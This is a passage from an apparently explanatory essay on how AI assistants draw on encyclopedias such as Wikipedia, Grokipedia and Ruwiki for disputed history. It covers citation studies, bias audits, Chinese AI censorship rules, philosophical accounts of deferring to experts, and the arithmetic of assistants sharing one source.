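Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted 2.6 million citations in Grokipedia to websites that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or worse. These made up 6.0 percent of Grokipedia's citations, twice the share in English Wikipedia. The count comes from the same data as Triedman and Mantzarlis's study, so the two are not independent. In that study, 12.7 percent of Wikipedia's citations were to sources rated generally reliable, compared with 7.7 percent of Grokipedia's.

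The contrast looks greater when counting articles than when counting citations. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes Indicator's finding that, on controversial topics, 85.3 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one unreliable source, against 53 percent of Wikipedia's. Part of that gap is due to article length. If 3 percent of all citations are to poor sources, an article with 40 citations has about a 70 percent chance of citing at least one poor source, and an article with 80 has a 91 percent chance, although its sources are no worse on average. The share of citations is therefore a fairer measure, and by that measure Grokipedia is about twice as bad as Wikipedia.

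These ratings come from Wikipedia's editors, and Musk's complaint is that those editors choose their sources badly, so a count based on their ratings can't refute him. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with scores that other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings of news sites. Websites with the lowest scores made up only 0.03 percent of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share in Wikipedia. The experts may share some of the Wikipedia editors' assumptions, and neither set of ratings covers most of the sources cited.

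Grokipedia has cited some poor sources. It linked to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and to the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia linked to neither. It also cited about 1,000 conversations with Grok. One of these, a source for the article on the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok described its own reply as partly speculative.

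### An audit by four AI judges

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested neutrality more directly in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, an audit from July 2026. They collected articles on 1,394 government members from many countries and asked four language models to rate each article from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". On average, the models rated 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 29.7 percent of the Wikipedia articles.

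| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated biased | Wikipedia articles rated biased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Grok | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek | 15.9% | 10.3% |
| Average | 39.0% | 29.7% |

The averages are a poor measure of how many articles are biased, because Claude rated most of them biased and DeepSeek very few. The comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable, because all four judges rated Grokipedia as more biased. Its articles tended to be more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from socially liberal parties. Wikipedia's articles tended to favour socially liberal politicians, but a politician's ideology explained only about 6 percent of the variation in its ratings, compared with about 22 percent for Grokipedia.

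The audit is circular in two ways. The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's, and the judge models were almost certainly pretrained on Wikipedia. A model trained many times on Wikipedia's articles may treat their tone as the standard for neutral writing.

Vlahos and colleagues checked the first problem by removing the definition and repeating the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. About 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same, so the wording of the prompt made little difference, but this check can't remove what the models learned in pretraining. The researchers also argue that the bias must be in the articles, since even Grok rated its own company's encyclopedia as less neutral. Grok's rating makes favouritism towards Wikipedia's rival an unlikely explanation, but Grok learned from Wikipedia too. The study had no human raters, who would have been a better check.

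It also covered only politicians, so its figures can't be applied directly to articles on wars or massacres. The best evidence about coverage of history is still the errors that people like Evans have found, which anyone can check without using an AI to judge neutrality.

### Grokipedia in other companies' assistants

Chatbots other than Musk's own also use Grokipedia. The Guardian's *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, cited Grokipedia nine times in answering more than a dozen questions. Some of the questions were about Iran's Basij militia, the ownership of an Iranian foundation, and Evans, who had been an expert witness when the Holocaust denier David Irving sued for libel and lost. ChatGPT repeated details about Evans's part in the trial that the Guardian had already shown to be false.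 Claude also cited Grokipedia, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*.

ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on more obscure topics, according to Digi Bangla Tech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI's Grokipedia in Responses* (2026). It did not cite Grokipedia when the Guardian asked about the attack on the US Capitol or about HIV and AIDS, subjects on which reporters had already found falsehoods in the encyclopedia. This fits the pattern of data voids seen with the Pravda sites. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search aims to use a broad range of public sources and viewpoints.

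Ahrefs, a company that sells data about search engines, gave The Verge larger counts, which Hart reported in *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Of 13.6 million ChatGPT responses, about 263,000 (1.9 percent) cited Grokipedia and 2.9 million (21 percent) cited Wikipedia, a ratio of about 1 to 11.

*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), published in March, reports a later count by Ahrefs that covered several AI products. It found 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of 1 to 70. This count included Google's AI summaries, which often cite Wikipedia and seldom cite Grokipedia, so the wider gap doesn't prove that Grokipedia had lost ground since January.

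Other evidence does point to a decline. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reports that Grokipedia surged in Google's results and then fell steeply, and that the same happened in Google's AI products and then in ChatGPT. Peec, which sells tools for tracking citations by AI assistants, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI products all cited Grokipedia less when the encyclopedia lost its Google ranking in early 2026. Peec argues that ChatGPT relies heavily on Google's search results. If so, Google's ranking system did more to limit Grokipedia's influence on ChatGPT than any decision OpenAI made about the encyclopedia.

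### Ruwiki

Vladimir Medeyko, a former head of the Russian association of Wikipedia supporters, announced Ruwiki in 2023. It began as a copy of Russian Wikipedia, whose volunteers had refused to follow the government's line on the invasion of Ukraine. Russian courts had repeatedly fined the Wikimedia Foundation for leaving the volunteers' articles online. Ruwiki's editors adapt their text to Russian law.

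That law covers the past as well as the present war. Since 2014 Russia has punished people for knowingly spreading false information about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. A 2021 law also forbids publicly equating the aims and actions of the Soviet leadership in that war with those of Nazi Germany. Historians elsewhere can argue about how far the two powers shared responsibility for destroying Poland in 1939, but a Russian encyclopedia that summarized that argument, giving each view its due weight, could break the law.

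*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych et al., 2025) compares more than 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the Russian Wikipedia originals. Ruwiki left the great majority unchanged, and Ukraine and Russian politics were prominent subjects of the changes it made. In recent history, the plainest difference is the name of the war in Ukraine, which Russian Wikipedia calls an invasion and Ruwiki calls a "special military operation", the Russian government's term.

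Ruwiki's articles on chemistry or medieval kings are therefore mostly Wikipedia's text, as are many Grokipedia articles. A developer who judged either site by a random sample of articles could rate it highly and still get the owner's version of the few events the owner cares about.

Ruwiki is more open than Grokipedia in that researchers could follow its individual edits and editors, because it uses the same software as Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis could not do this for Grokipedia and had to compare finished texts.

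Russian contractors have also planned encyclopedias that would hide their origin. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that leaked files from the Social Design Agency included plans for sites in the style of Wikipedia. The agency is a Moscow firm under American and European sanctions for its part in a campaign that imitated the websites of Western newspapers. An assistant that searches the web might use an imitation encyclopedia because short factual articles are easy to quote, but the plans are not evidence that any assistant has done so. The political scientist Thomas Rid, who studied earlier leaks from the agency, concluded that it exaggerated its successes to its clients in the Russian government.

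### Official history in Chinese assistants

The Chinese government limits what AI assistants can say about history, but no Chinese law names one book or website as the source for their answers. Within those limits, much of what assistants say follows official history.

Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power or national unity. An official technical standard from 2024 sets out tests for this. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those tested. Under the same standard, companies should not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent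 of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

China restricts what people may say about history. In 2021, its internet regulator opened a hotline for reporting "historical nihilism", its term for accounts that challenge the Communist Party's version of the past. That year, China also made defaming national heroes and martyrs a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The party also adopted a resolution on its own history, which describes the 1989 protests as a "severe political disturbance" against which the party took a clear stand. The resolution does not mention the people soldiers killed.

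DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, declined to discuss what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 when the Guardian tried it in January 2025. It did answer about Taiwan, saying that the island had been part of China since ancient times. That is the Chinese government's position, but no dynasty on the mainland governed Taiwan before the Qing took it in the 1680s. Users can tell from the refusal that something is missing, but the problem with the Taiwan answer is harder to notice because it reads like ordinary encyclopedia text and doesn't name the government as its source.

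Tests of this kind can't show whether the official account came from the training data, from later training or from a filter added to the finished product. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and American models on questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Some of that difference could come from pretraining on censored Chinese text, even if nobody at the company had written a rule about the event.

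### What changes with the owner

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Ruwiki | Official history in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change an entry | Almost anyone, though some subjects require experience | Grok, under xAI's control | Its editors, within Russian law | The party and the state |
| Who can see the change | Everyone, though not the person behind an account | Readers see a partial and sometimes wrong log | Researchers could trace edits | The public sees the finished text |
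| Who can appeal | Any editor, to other editors | Readers, to Grok | Users, but not against the law | Nobody outside the party, in practice |
| What the owner gains | Donations, whatever an article concludes | Influence over how people see Musk, his companies and his opponents | A site that can operate legally in Russia | Support for the party's right to rule |

The right to appeal seems to matter most. Volunteers can be as partisan as any company, and the nationalists who ran Croatian Wikipedia also blocked their critics. But editors from other language editions could eventually remove their leader. When Grok stopped reviewing suggestions, its most active contributors could only complain on social media. DiResta and Robertson found that the 13 busiest had together made nearly 40,000 suggestions.

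Private ownership has advantages too. xAI could correct a false sentence at once, without waiting for volunteers to agree. Someone defamed in a Grokipedia article also knows which company published it, whereas American law generally protects the Wikimedia Foundation from liability for what its volunteers write. But the first advantage depends on the owner wanting the correction, and the second depends on the injured person being alive and able to afford a lawyer, which excludes the victims of a massacre a century ago.

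The owners also differ in what they stand to gain from a particular account of the past. The Wikimedia Foundation receives donations whether the article on Gaza uses the word "genocide" itself or attributes it to others, although individual editors may care a great deal. Musk owns the company that runs Grokipedia, which covers him and his opponents. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, called it "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project" in an interview with CJR. The Chinese Communist Party has the most at stake, because it bases its claim to govern partly on the history it asks assistants to respect.

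## When quoting one source is a reasonable rule

A developer who has found an encyclopedia whose owner gains nothing from any particular account of the past still has to decide whether the assistant should repeat the encyclopedia's contents or weigh them against other evidence. Philosophers have argued about the same choice for people who consult experts, and part of their argument depends on arithmetic.

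### Authorities and advisers

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended full deference in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, adapting the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Her central claim, as quoted in Baril's review, is that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing". The other reasons still exist but no longer count. Zagzebski compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the risk of a ticket against being late.

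The reason also doesn't depend on what the authority believes, since one would have the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority did. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a reference work can presumably be one too. An assistant that switched from "genocide" to "relocation" because its encyclopedia had done so would be following this account exactly.

The main argument for quoting one source is that a reader who overrules a more reliable source will make more mistakes. Suppose an encyclopedia is wrong on 10 of every 100 questions and a reader working alone is wrong on 30. The reader gives the encyclopedia extra weight but still overrules it on 20 questions. Raz, whom Lackey (2018) quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argued that the reader's error rate on those 20 is as high as when working alone. The reader would then make about 6 mistakes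 on them, where the encyclopedia would have made 2, and 14 instead of 10 over all 100 questions.

Raz assumes that the reader has no other relevant information. Lackey replies that people often do, and that a better policy is to follow the authority except when they know it is wrong. She is right that this policy would produce fewer mistakes, as long as people can tell knowing from feeling sure, but a convinced Holocaust denier also feels sure. People whose confidence is a poor guide are therefore better off with Raz's advice than with Lackey's, which suits people who can recognize an error.

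Lackey also asks what happens when an authority makes an outrageous claim. Her example is a churchgoer whose pastor, her moral authority, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no reason left to reject the claim. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that someone is no authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. But to notice this, the patient has to weigh evidence by comparing the prescription with what they already know about pills.

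*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) objects to Zagzebski's view with cases where a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. On that view, someone who had read the missionaries' and diplomats' reports from 1915 would have to set those reports aside and believe the deportations happened because an encyclopedia describes them.

Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are weighed with other evidence. Courts use expert witnesses this way, and jurors often hear one from each side. An adviser also has to be able to explain her opinion. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only because a competent colleague mentioned it to her, and she hasn't seen the scans, so she can't answer questions about it. Lackey concludes that although Matilda knows the diagnosis,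 she shouldn't have asserted it flatly as an expert. An assistant that has only an encyclopedia's sentence to go on is in the same position, but it can still produce fluent answers to follow-up questions.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the adviser view to people who consult AI systems, and recommends that they treat an output as one "contributory reason" among others. This is sensible, but users can do it only if they know where the answer came from. Someone who reads a sentence on Wikipedia and then again in an assistant's answer may count it as two reasons.

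### Choosing between experts

Most people can't directly assess a dispute between specialists. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their track records. A developer could use the same list to choose between the academic encyclopedia and the Turkish ministry's overview as a source on the events of 1915.

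A novice usually can't check an expert's technical premises but can see whether one side answers the other's objections. If the ministry explains the deportations by the need to protect supply routes, a novice can check whether it also explains deportations far from the front. Goldman warns against being impressed by quick, smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can give. The warning applies even more to language models, because they write smoothly whatever the evidence.

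A source's interests are often easier to check than its arguments. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A ministry that speaks for one side in a dispute has an obvious interest in the answer. That is a good reason to prefer the academic encyclopedia if the two are otherwise equal, though it doesn't prove that the ministry is wrong.

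Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence, because some expert claims become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Historical claims can be checked this way less often. The nearest equivalent is when an archive opens or an inquiry publishes its findings, as Poland's state historical institute did on the Jedwabne murders. A developer can also test an encyclopedia on undisputed dates and offices, though a good score on those is only weak evidence of how well it explains motives.

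### The deference formula

Philosophers also express complete deference as a formula. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, a listener who defers to her completely will put it at 60 percent too. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the general rule, where H is any claim within the expert's subject:

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

In words, my probability for a claim, given that the expert's is x, should be x. The listener is relying on both the forecaster's information and her judgement, so the formula fails if either is lacking. If she is drunk, her judgement is no longer worth following. If the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds, her 5 percent chance of rain is too low, because she doesn't know about the seeding. Elga would then ask what she would think if she knew:

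P(H | the expert's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is the listener's extra information. An assistant that had read about Israel's June 2026 vote but was using an encyclopedia last revised in April would be in the listener's position. It should answer as the encyclopedia's writers would have if they had known about the vote.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even with this repair. A listener who hears a forecaster confidently predict that it will rain eggplants should conclude that the forecaster is crazy. And nobody can be certain that they chose a good expert.

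The formula also fails for experts who doubt themselves, as Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better*. If an expert is only 70 percent sure that her opinions are the ones to follow, someone who takes that as given is 100 percent sure of it, and so can't match all her opinions. Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring that she make one's decisions, whatever the decision is about. They add that people defer on some questions and not others. One might trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. A developer may likewise trust an encyclopedia for the date of a deportation order but not for the motive behind it.

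Following two sources at once can make a reader's probabilities inconsistent. Suppose a reader plans to adopt Britannica's probability for a claim after learning only that figure, Wikipedia's after learning only that one, and a fixed weighted average after learning both. If Britannica's figure is 80 percent, the reader's becomes 80 percent too. But the reader still plans to average it with Wikipedia's, so the plan is consistent only if the reader expects Wikipedia's figure to be 80 percent on average. Likewise, a reader who learns Wikipedia's figure first must expect Britannica's to equal it on average. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that both conditions can hold only if the reader is certain that the two sources will never differ.

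Gallow sees two options. The reader can rank the sources and follow the higher-ranked one when they disagree, which is still a one-source rule with the other source as a backup. Or the reader can stop deferring fully to either, which amounts to treating both as advisers.

### Counting copies

Encyclopedias usually state claims without a probability, so a reader has to go by how often the encyclopedia is right. Suppose an encyclopedia is right 90 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and the reader starts with even odds. The encyclopedia is nine times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. If it does support the claim, the odds become 9 to 1, and the reader's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

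If good evidence had already put the odds at 9 to 1 against the claim, the same encyclopedia entry would only bring them to even. A source that is right 90 percent of the time can therefore still leave a very surprising claim in doubt.

Suppose that five news outlets report the claim. If each had investigated it independently and was right 90 percent of the time, the reader could multiply the odds by nine for each outlet, giving 59,049 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99998. If all five copied the encyclopedia, their reports add no evidence, and the probability is still 0.9.

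Goldman uses the example of a guru and his followers to prove the general point that a second opinion is evidence only if its holder would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A blind follower would agree either way. An outlet that copies 40 percent of what it reads without checking also adds no evidence, because it is just as likely to copy a false claim as a true one. An outlet that checks before it copies does add evidence. If it repeats 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, its agreement triples the odds that the claim is true to 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96.

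An encyclopedia can also end up citing copies of its own claim as evidence for it, which is called circular citation. On 6 February 2012, a university lecturer warned a class not to use Wikipedia as a source. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a student named Alex then edited the article on the toaster to name the friend sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters, as its inventor. A year later Alex created an article about MacMasters, using an edited photograph of himself as the portrait. The Daily Mirror, more than a dozen books and a Scottish government website repeated the claim. Alex told the BBC that he then cited such reports as sources for the article.

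In July 2022 a 15-year-old boy noticed that the portrait looked fake and posted about it online. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion less than a day after hearing of it. By then, a reader who checked the footnotes would have found news articles and books that all seemed to confirm the story. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* calls it practically impossible to find out how many other claims have the same history.

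Language models can create another loop. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) reports a 2024 finding that more than 5 percent of new Wikipedia articles contained passages that AI had probably written. If editors don't remove such a passage, the next model will be trained on it as encyclopedia text.

### Ten assistants and one source

Capture makes dependence on one source more dangerous, because the resulting errors are deliberate. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a group has captured a source, and that a captured source is always wrong on the disputed question while an uncaptured one is right 95 percent of the time. The total chance of error is then 9.75 percent, with 5 points from capture and 4.75 (5 percent of the remaining 95) from ordinary mistakes.

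If an assistant instead follows the majority of three independent sources on a yes-or-no question, it errs only when at least two are wrong. If each source has a 9.75 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of that is 3 × 0.0975² × 0.9025 + 0.0975³, or about 2.7 percent.

The gain from taking a majority vote among three sources depends on two assumptions. The first is that a different group would have to capture each source. If a single campaign had a 5 percent chance of capturing all three, the majority would be wrong about 5.7 percent of the time. The second is that the sources are about equally good. If one is right 95 percent of the time and the other two only 70 percent, the majority is right only 89 percent of the time, and the assistant would do better to follow the best source alone.

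Now consider ten assistants, each relying on one source with the 9.75 percent error rate:

| | All ten use the same source | Each uses a separate, independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of wrong answers | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 9.75% | About 1 in 13 billion |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 9.75% | 64% |
| Chance that two assistants are right if they agree | 90.25% | 98.8% |

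Average accuracy is the same in both columns, so a developer who tests only its own product won't notice the difference, but a user who asks a second assistant will. The second answer can expose a mistake or justify more confidence only if the assistants use separate sources, because assistants that share a source always agree.

The public can end up worse off even when each developer reasonably chooses the most accurate source available. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that this can happen when many decision-makers adopt the same scoring rule. The rule looks best to each of them, but sharing it makes their failures coincide.

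The right-hand column is an ideal, however, because assistants already make many of the same mistakes as one another without any rule about sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies.

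*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. Likely causes include overlapping training data, similar later training and similar designs. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, since many models can get the same hard questions wrong. None of these studies tested disputed history, but they suggest that a one-source rule would reduce independence less than the table implies, because the models' errors are already correlated.

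### Why the numbers don't settle a classification

All these calculations assume that a source is either right or wrong, and that someone can check which. This is usually possible, at least in principle, for a date or a signed order. Whether an event was a genocide depends partly on facts of that kind, including what the leaders intended, and the arithmetic applies to those. It also depends on what the word means and how much evidence of intent is enough. Two historians who agree on every document can still disagree about the label, because one uses the 1948 convention's definition and the other a broader one. If three encyclopedias use the broader definition, a majority vote among them shows which definition is more common in encyclopedias.

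Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey discusses, similarly argues that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check on who gets things right, and that moral expertise has no such check. Classifications are easier to assess because their factual part can be checked, but no later observation will show which definition was correct. So nobody can calculate how often an encyclopedia's classifications are right without first deciding which ones are right.

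An encyclopedia can still be a good authority on where a debate stands. Goldman separates the main questions in a field from secondary ones about the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. People who disagree completely about whether an event was a genocide may agree about which scholars and courts have said it was. An assistant could reasonably defer to one good source on who holds which view, and under which definition, while attributing the classification itself to those who make it.

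### The case for a one-source rule

A developer might adopt a simple rule that the assistant gives one named encyclopedia's account of disputed history. One advantage is that outsiders can trace the answers. If the assistant names the article and its date, a critic can compare the answer with the article and show exactly where they differ. Critics can't do this when the assistant gives its own view. Few users will follow the link, but a handful of journalists and researchers who do can find a fault that affects millions of answers. The benefit disappears if the assistant answers from pretraining, because then even the developer can't be sure that it followed the article.

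The rule also lets people correct errors in public, and a single correction reaches every assistant that looks up the article. In the MacMasters case, editors acted within a day of hearing about the hoax, and no developer had to do anything. But the hoax had lasted ten years, and the correction didn't change the books that had copied it. Public correction works well once somebody notices an error, so it helps most when many knowledgeable people with opposed views read the article, and least when the subject is an obscure massacre.

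A third argument is that the rule limits the developer's control over which version of history the assistant gives. The developer still chooses the encyclopedia, but if it commits to one in advance, it can't tailor the assistant's answers about future wars. The commitment has to be public and hard to reverse, because a developer that can quietly change encyclopedias whenever an article becomes awkward is still choosing the history. The rule also doesn't restrain a developer that owns the encyclopedia, as xAI owns Grokipedia.

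An assistant with a fixed source has a reason not to give way when a user insists that a massacre never happened. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, thinks moral advice is similarly useful because it ends one's reflections. A person who keeps deliberating may talk themselves into the answer they wanted. But a fixed source would also prevent the assistant from changing its answer when a historian presents a newly found order for the killings. A better rule would let the assistant depart from its source when someone gives it evidence that others can check, but not when a user merely repeats a claim. Deniers cite documents too, so the assistant would still have to judge whether a document supports the claim.

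### The case against

The most common objection is that choosing the source is itself a judgement about history. No rule can avoid that judgement, but a developer makes it once instead of judging ten thousand events separately. The developer can also use Goldman's tests, publish its reasons and invite criticism before anyone knows how the source will cover the next dispute. The objection is more serious for subjects on which the chosen source is unusually bad. The quality of Croatian Wikipedia's chemistry articles, for example, was no guide to the quality of its article on Jasenovac. A developer could try to avoid such cases by choosing a source for each subject, but it would then be making many of the judgements that the rule was meant to remove.

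Shared error is harder to answer because it gets worse as more assistants adopt the rule. One assistant that follows Wikipedia barely reduces the variety of accounts people can find. If every popular assistant follows it, a captured article misleads all their users at once, and capturing that article becomes far more valuable. The 5 percent chance of capture in the calculation would then be too low. Developers could reduce the danger by choosing different encyclopedias, but only if those encyclopedias don't copy from one another. Ruwiki and much of Grokipedia were copied from Wikipedia.

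The last objection is that following the rule can be dishonest. An assistant might have retrieved both Wikipedia's old claim that there was an extermination camp in Warsaw and a historian's work showing that there wasn't. If it had followed the rule and repeated the claim, it would have told the user something it had good reason to think false. Adding "according to Wikipedia" would have made the sentence true, but most people would still have assumed that the assistant knew of no serious reason to doubt the claim.

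This objection defeats the strict version of the rule, under which the source replaces all other evidence, but not a weaker version in which the assistant starts from one named source and mentions strong evidence against it. In the Warsaw case, the assistant could have given Wikipedia's claim and added that historians of the camp rejected it. It would have had to judge for itself that the historians were worth mentioning.

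## Presenting several sources

An assistant that starts from one encyclopedia and adds strong evidence against it still lets that encyclopedia frame the answer. It could instead collect accounts from several traditions, compare them, and report where they agree and disagree. An article controlled by one side would do less damage, and users would learn that a dispute exists. But the model or its developer would have to make far more judgements than if the assistant quoted one article.

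### The procedure, applied to 1915

The assistant begins by looking for accounts by people with different loyalties and evidence. For the killings of Armenians, it might use the academic encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the Turkish foreign ministry's overview, a history by an Armenian scholar, and reports by diplomats from Germany, the Ottoman Empire's ally. The first ten English pages from a search engine would be a poor substitute, because several might follow the same encyclopedia.

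It then breaks each account into single claims, such as "the government ordered the deportations". This makes it easier to see when two articles agree on most of what happened, even if they differ completely in tone.

Next, it matches claims about the same thing and looks for contradictions. Some apparent contradictions disappear on a closer reading. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for when Toyota "first came" that returned 1933, 1937 and 1955, because the pages dated different events in the company's history. Similarly, the two comparisons of Turkish and Armenian losses, by number and by share of the population, are compatible. But the Turkish ministry's denial that the government planned to kill Armenians contradicts what most historians conclude.

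The assistant then has to weigh the claims that really conflict. It should ask who was in a position to know, who has an interest in the answer, and which accounts rely on the same documents. German diplomats' reports of massacres deserve more weight than the ministry's denial, since the diplomats had little reason to invent crimes by an ally.

Finally, the model states settled facts plainly, identifies who holds each disputed view, and indicates how much support each view has. The weighing is easy to leave out because an answer can look complete without it.

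### How much Wikipedia's language editions differ

Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions are an obvious place to find several accounts of one event. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), the editions' communities can interpret the neutrality rule somewhat differently.

Creanga and colleagues studied three events in Romanian history that neighbouring countries remember differently. One is the Battle of Posada in 1330, between Hungary and Wallachia, a principality that is now part of Romania. In February 2026 the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the battle had 119 citations, and only two sources appeared in more than one edition.

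A language model used the surrounding text to classify each citation by whether the article used it to support a pro-Romanian account (a heroic defence), a pro-Hungarian one (a treacherous trap) or neither. The citation counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Edition | Citations | Pro-Romanian | Pro-Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 45 | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Hungarian | 52 | 23.1% | 25.0% |
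| English | 22 | 31.8% | 0% |

The English article, which assistants are probably most likely to use, had no pro-Hungarian citations. An article like this can follow every rule about neutral wording and still give one nation's account, because its editors drew on that nation's historians.

The lack of shared sources is partly due to language, since Romanian editors cite books they can read. The researchers also had no undisputed subject for comparison, so we don't know whether two shared sources out of 119 is unusual. Human checkers mostly agreed with the model's labels, but they were native speakers of the languages concerned and may have shared the national views the researchers were trying to measure.

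For the other two events, a model scored 29 versions of the articles, dating from 2005 to 2024, on how far they favoured the Romanian side. One event was the Soviet occupation in 1940 of Bessarabia, then part of Romania. The Romanian article's score fell from 76 out of 100 in 2010 to 55 in 2024. The Russian article scored between 30 and 65 for years and then jumped to 72, which made it more favourable to Romania than the Romanian article. The Russian article had hardly mentioned Soviet deportations before 2024. Creanga and colleagues speculate that Russian editors became more critical of Soviet expansion after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

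These scores are rough because they depend partly on the model's confidence in its label, so a higher score may mean only that the model labeled an article's side with more confidence. Still, an assistant that used the Russian edition to represent "the Russian view" could have reported quite different views in 2020 and 2024.

*Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 16,058 articles in 20 languages about battles in 158 wars since 1900. Xia and Gomez-Zara translated the articles into English, used software to extract who did what to whom, and scored the verbs for how much power they give each party. In "Jack trapped Alice", for example, Jack scores higher than Alice. In articles about battles involving the language community's own country, the Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions gave that country's side more power than the enemy, while the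 Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions gave it less.

Much of this reflects who won. The correlation between the share of battles a side won and its advantage in power was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even a fair article about a defeat will have fewer sentences in which the losing army captures something. But some differences between languages remained after the researchers accounted for the result of each battle.

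Editions gave similar accounts of wars in which their communities had not fought, with similarity scores of 0.7 to 0.9 out of 1. This suggests that an assistant could look for an article from an edition whose speakers had no part in the conflict, such as the Finnish article on a war between Ethiopia and Sudan. However, Xia and Gomez-Zara used different methods to measure this similarity and the differences, so it is unclear how much closer the uninvolved editions are to each other. Some of these editions may also agree because their editors translated the same English article.

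### Telling a model to preserve a disagreement

Creanga and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write a neutral summary from articles that disagree. They used the third event, the 1462 night raid by the Wallachian prince Vlad the Impaler on the Ottoman sultan's camp. A model extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles, paired those that conflicted and wrote summaries under four different instructions. A separate copy of a model then scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

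| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, say which source claims what, and don't resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the plain instruction, the model tried to settle the dispute and often adopted one side's version, for instance on whether the raid had succeeded.

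The researchers define a neutral summary as one that describes the conflict and attributes each claim without endorsing any. The last instruction asks for almost exactly that, so its perfect score shows mainly that the model followed the instruction. The result for the historian instruction is more informative, because that instruction doubled the plain score without mentioning conflict. However, the test covered only one event, and no person judged the summaries.

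A more serious problem is that this procedure matches claims and then writes the summary without weighing them. That may be acceptable for a medieval raid known mostly from partisan accounts. But a summary of the events of 1915 could get full marks for neutrality by giving the historians and the Turkish ministry one sentence each, and would lose marks for saying which of them the evidence supports. Creanga and colleagues recognize this danger and say that future systems will also need rigorous fact-checking.

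### Tests with conflicting documents

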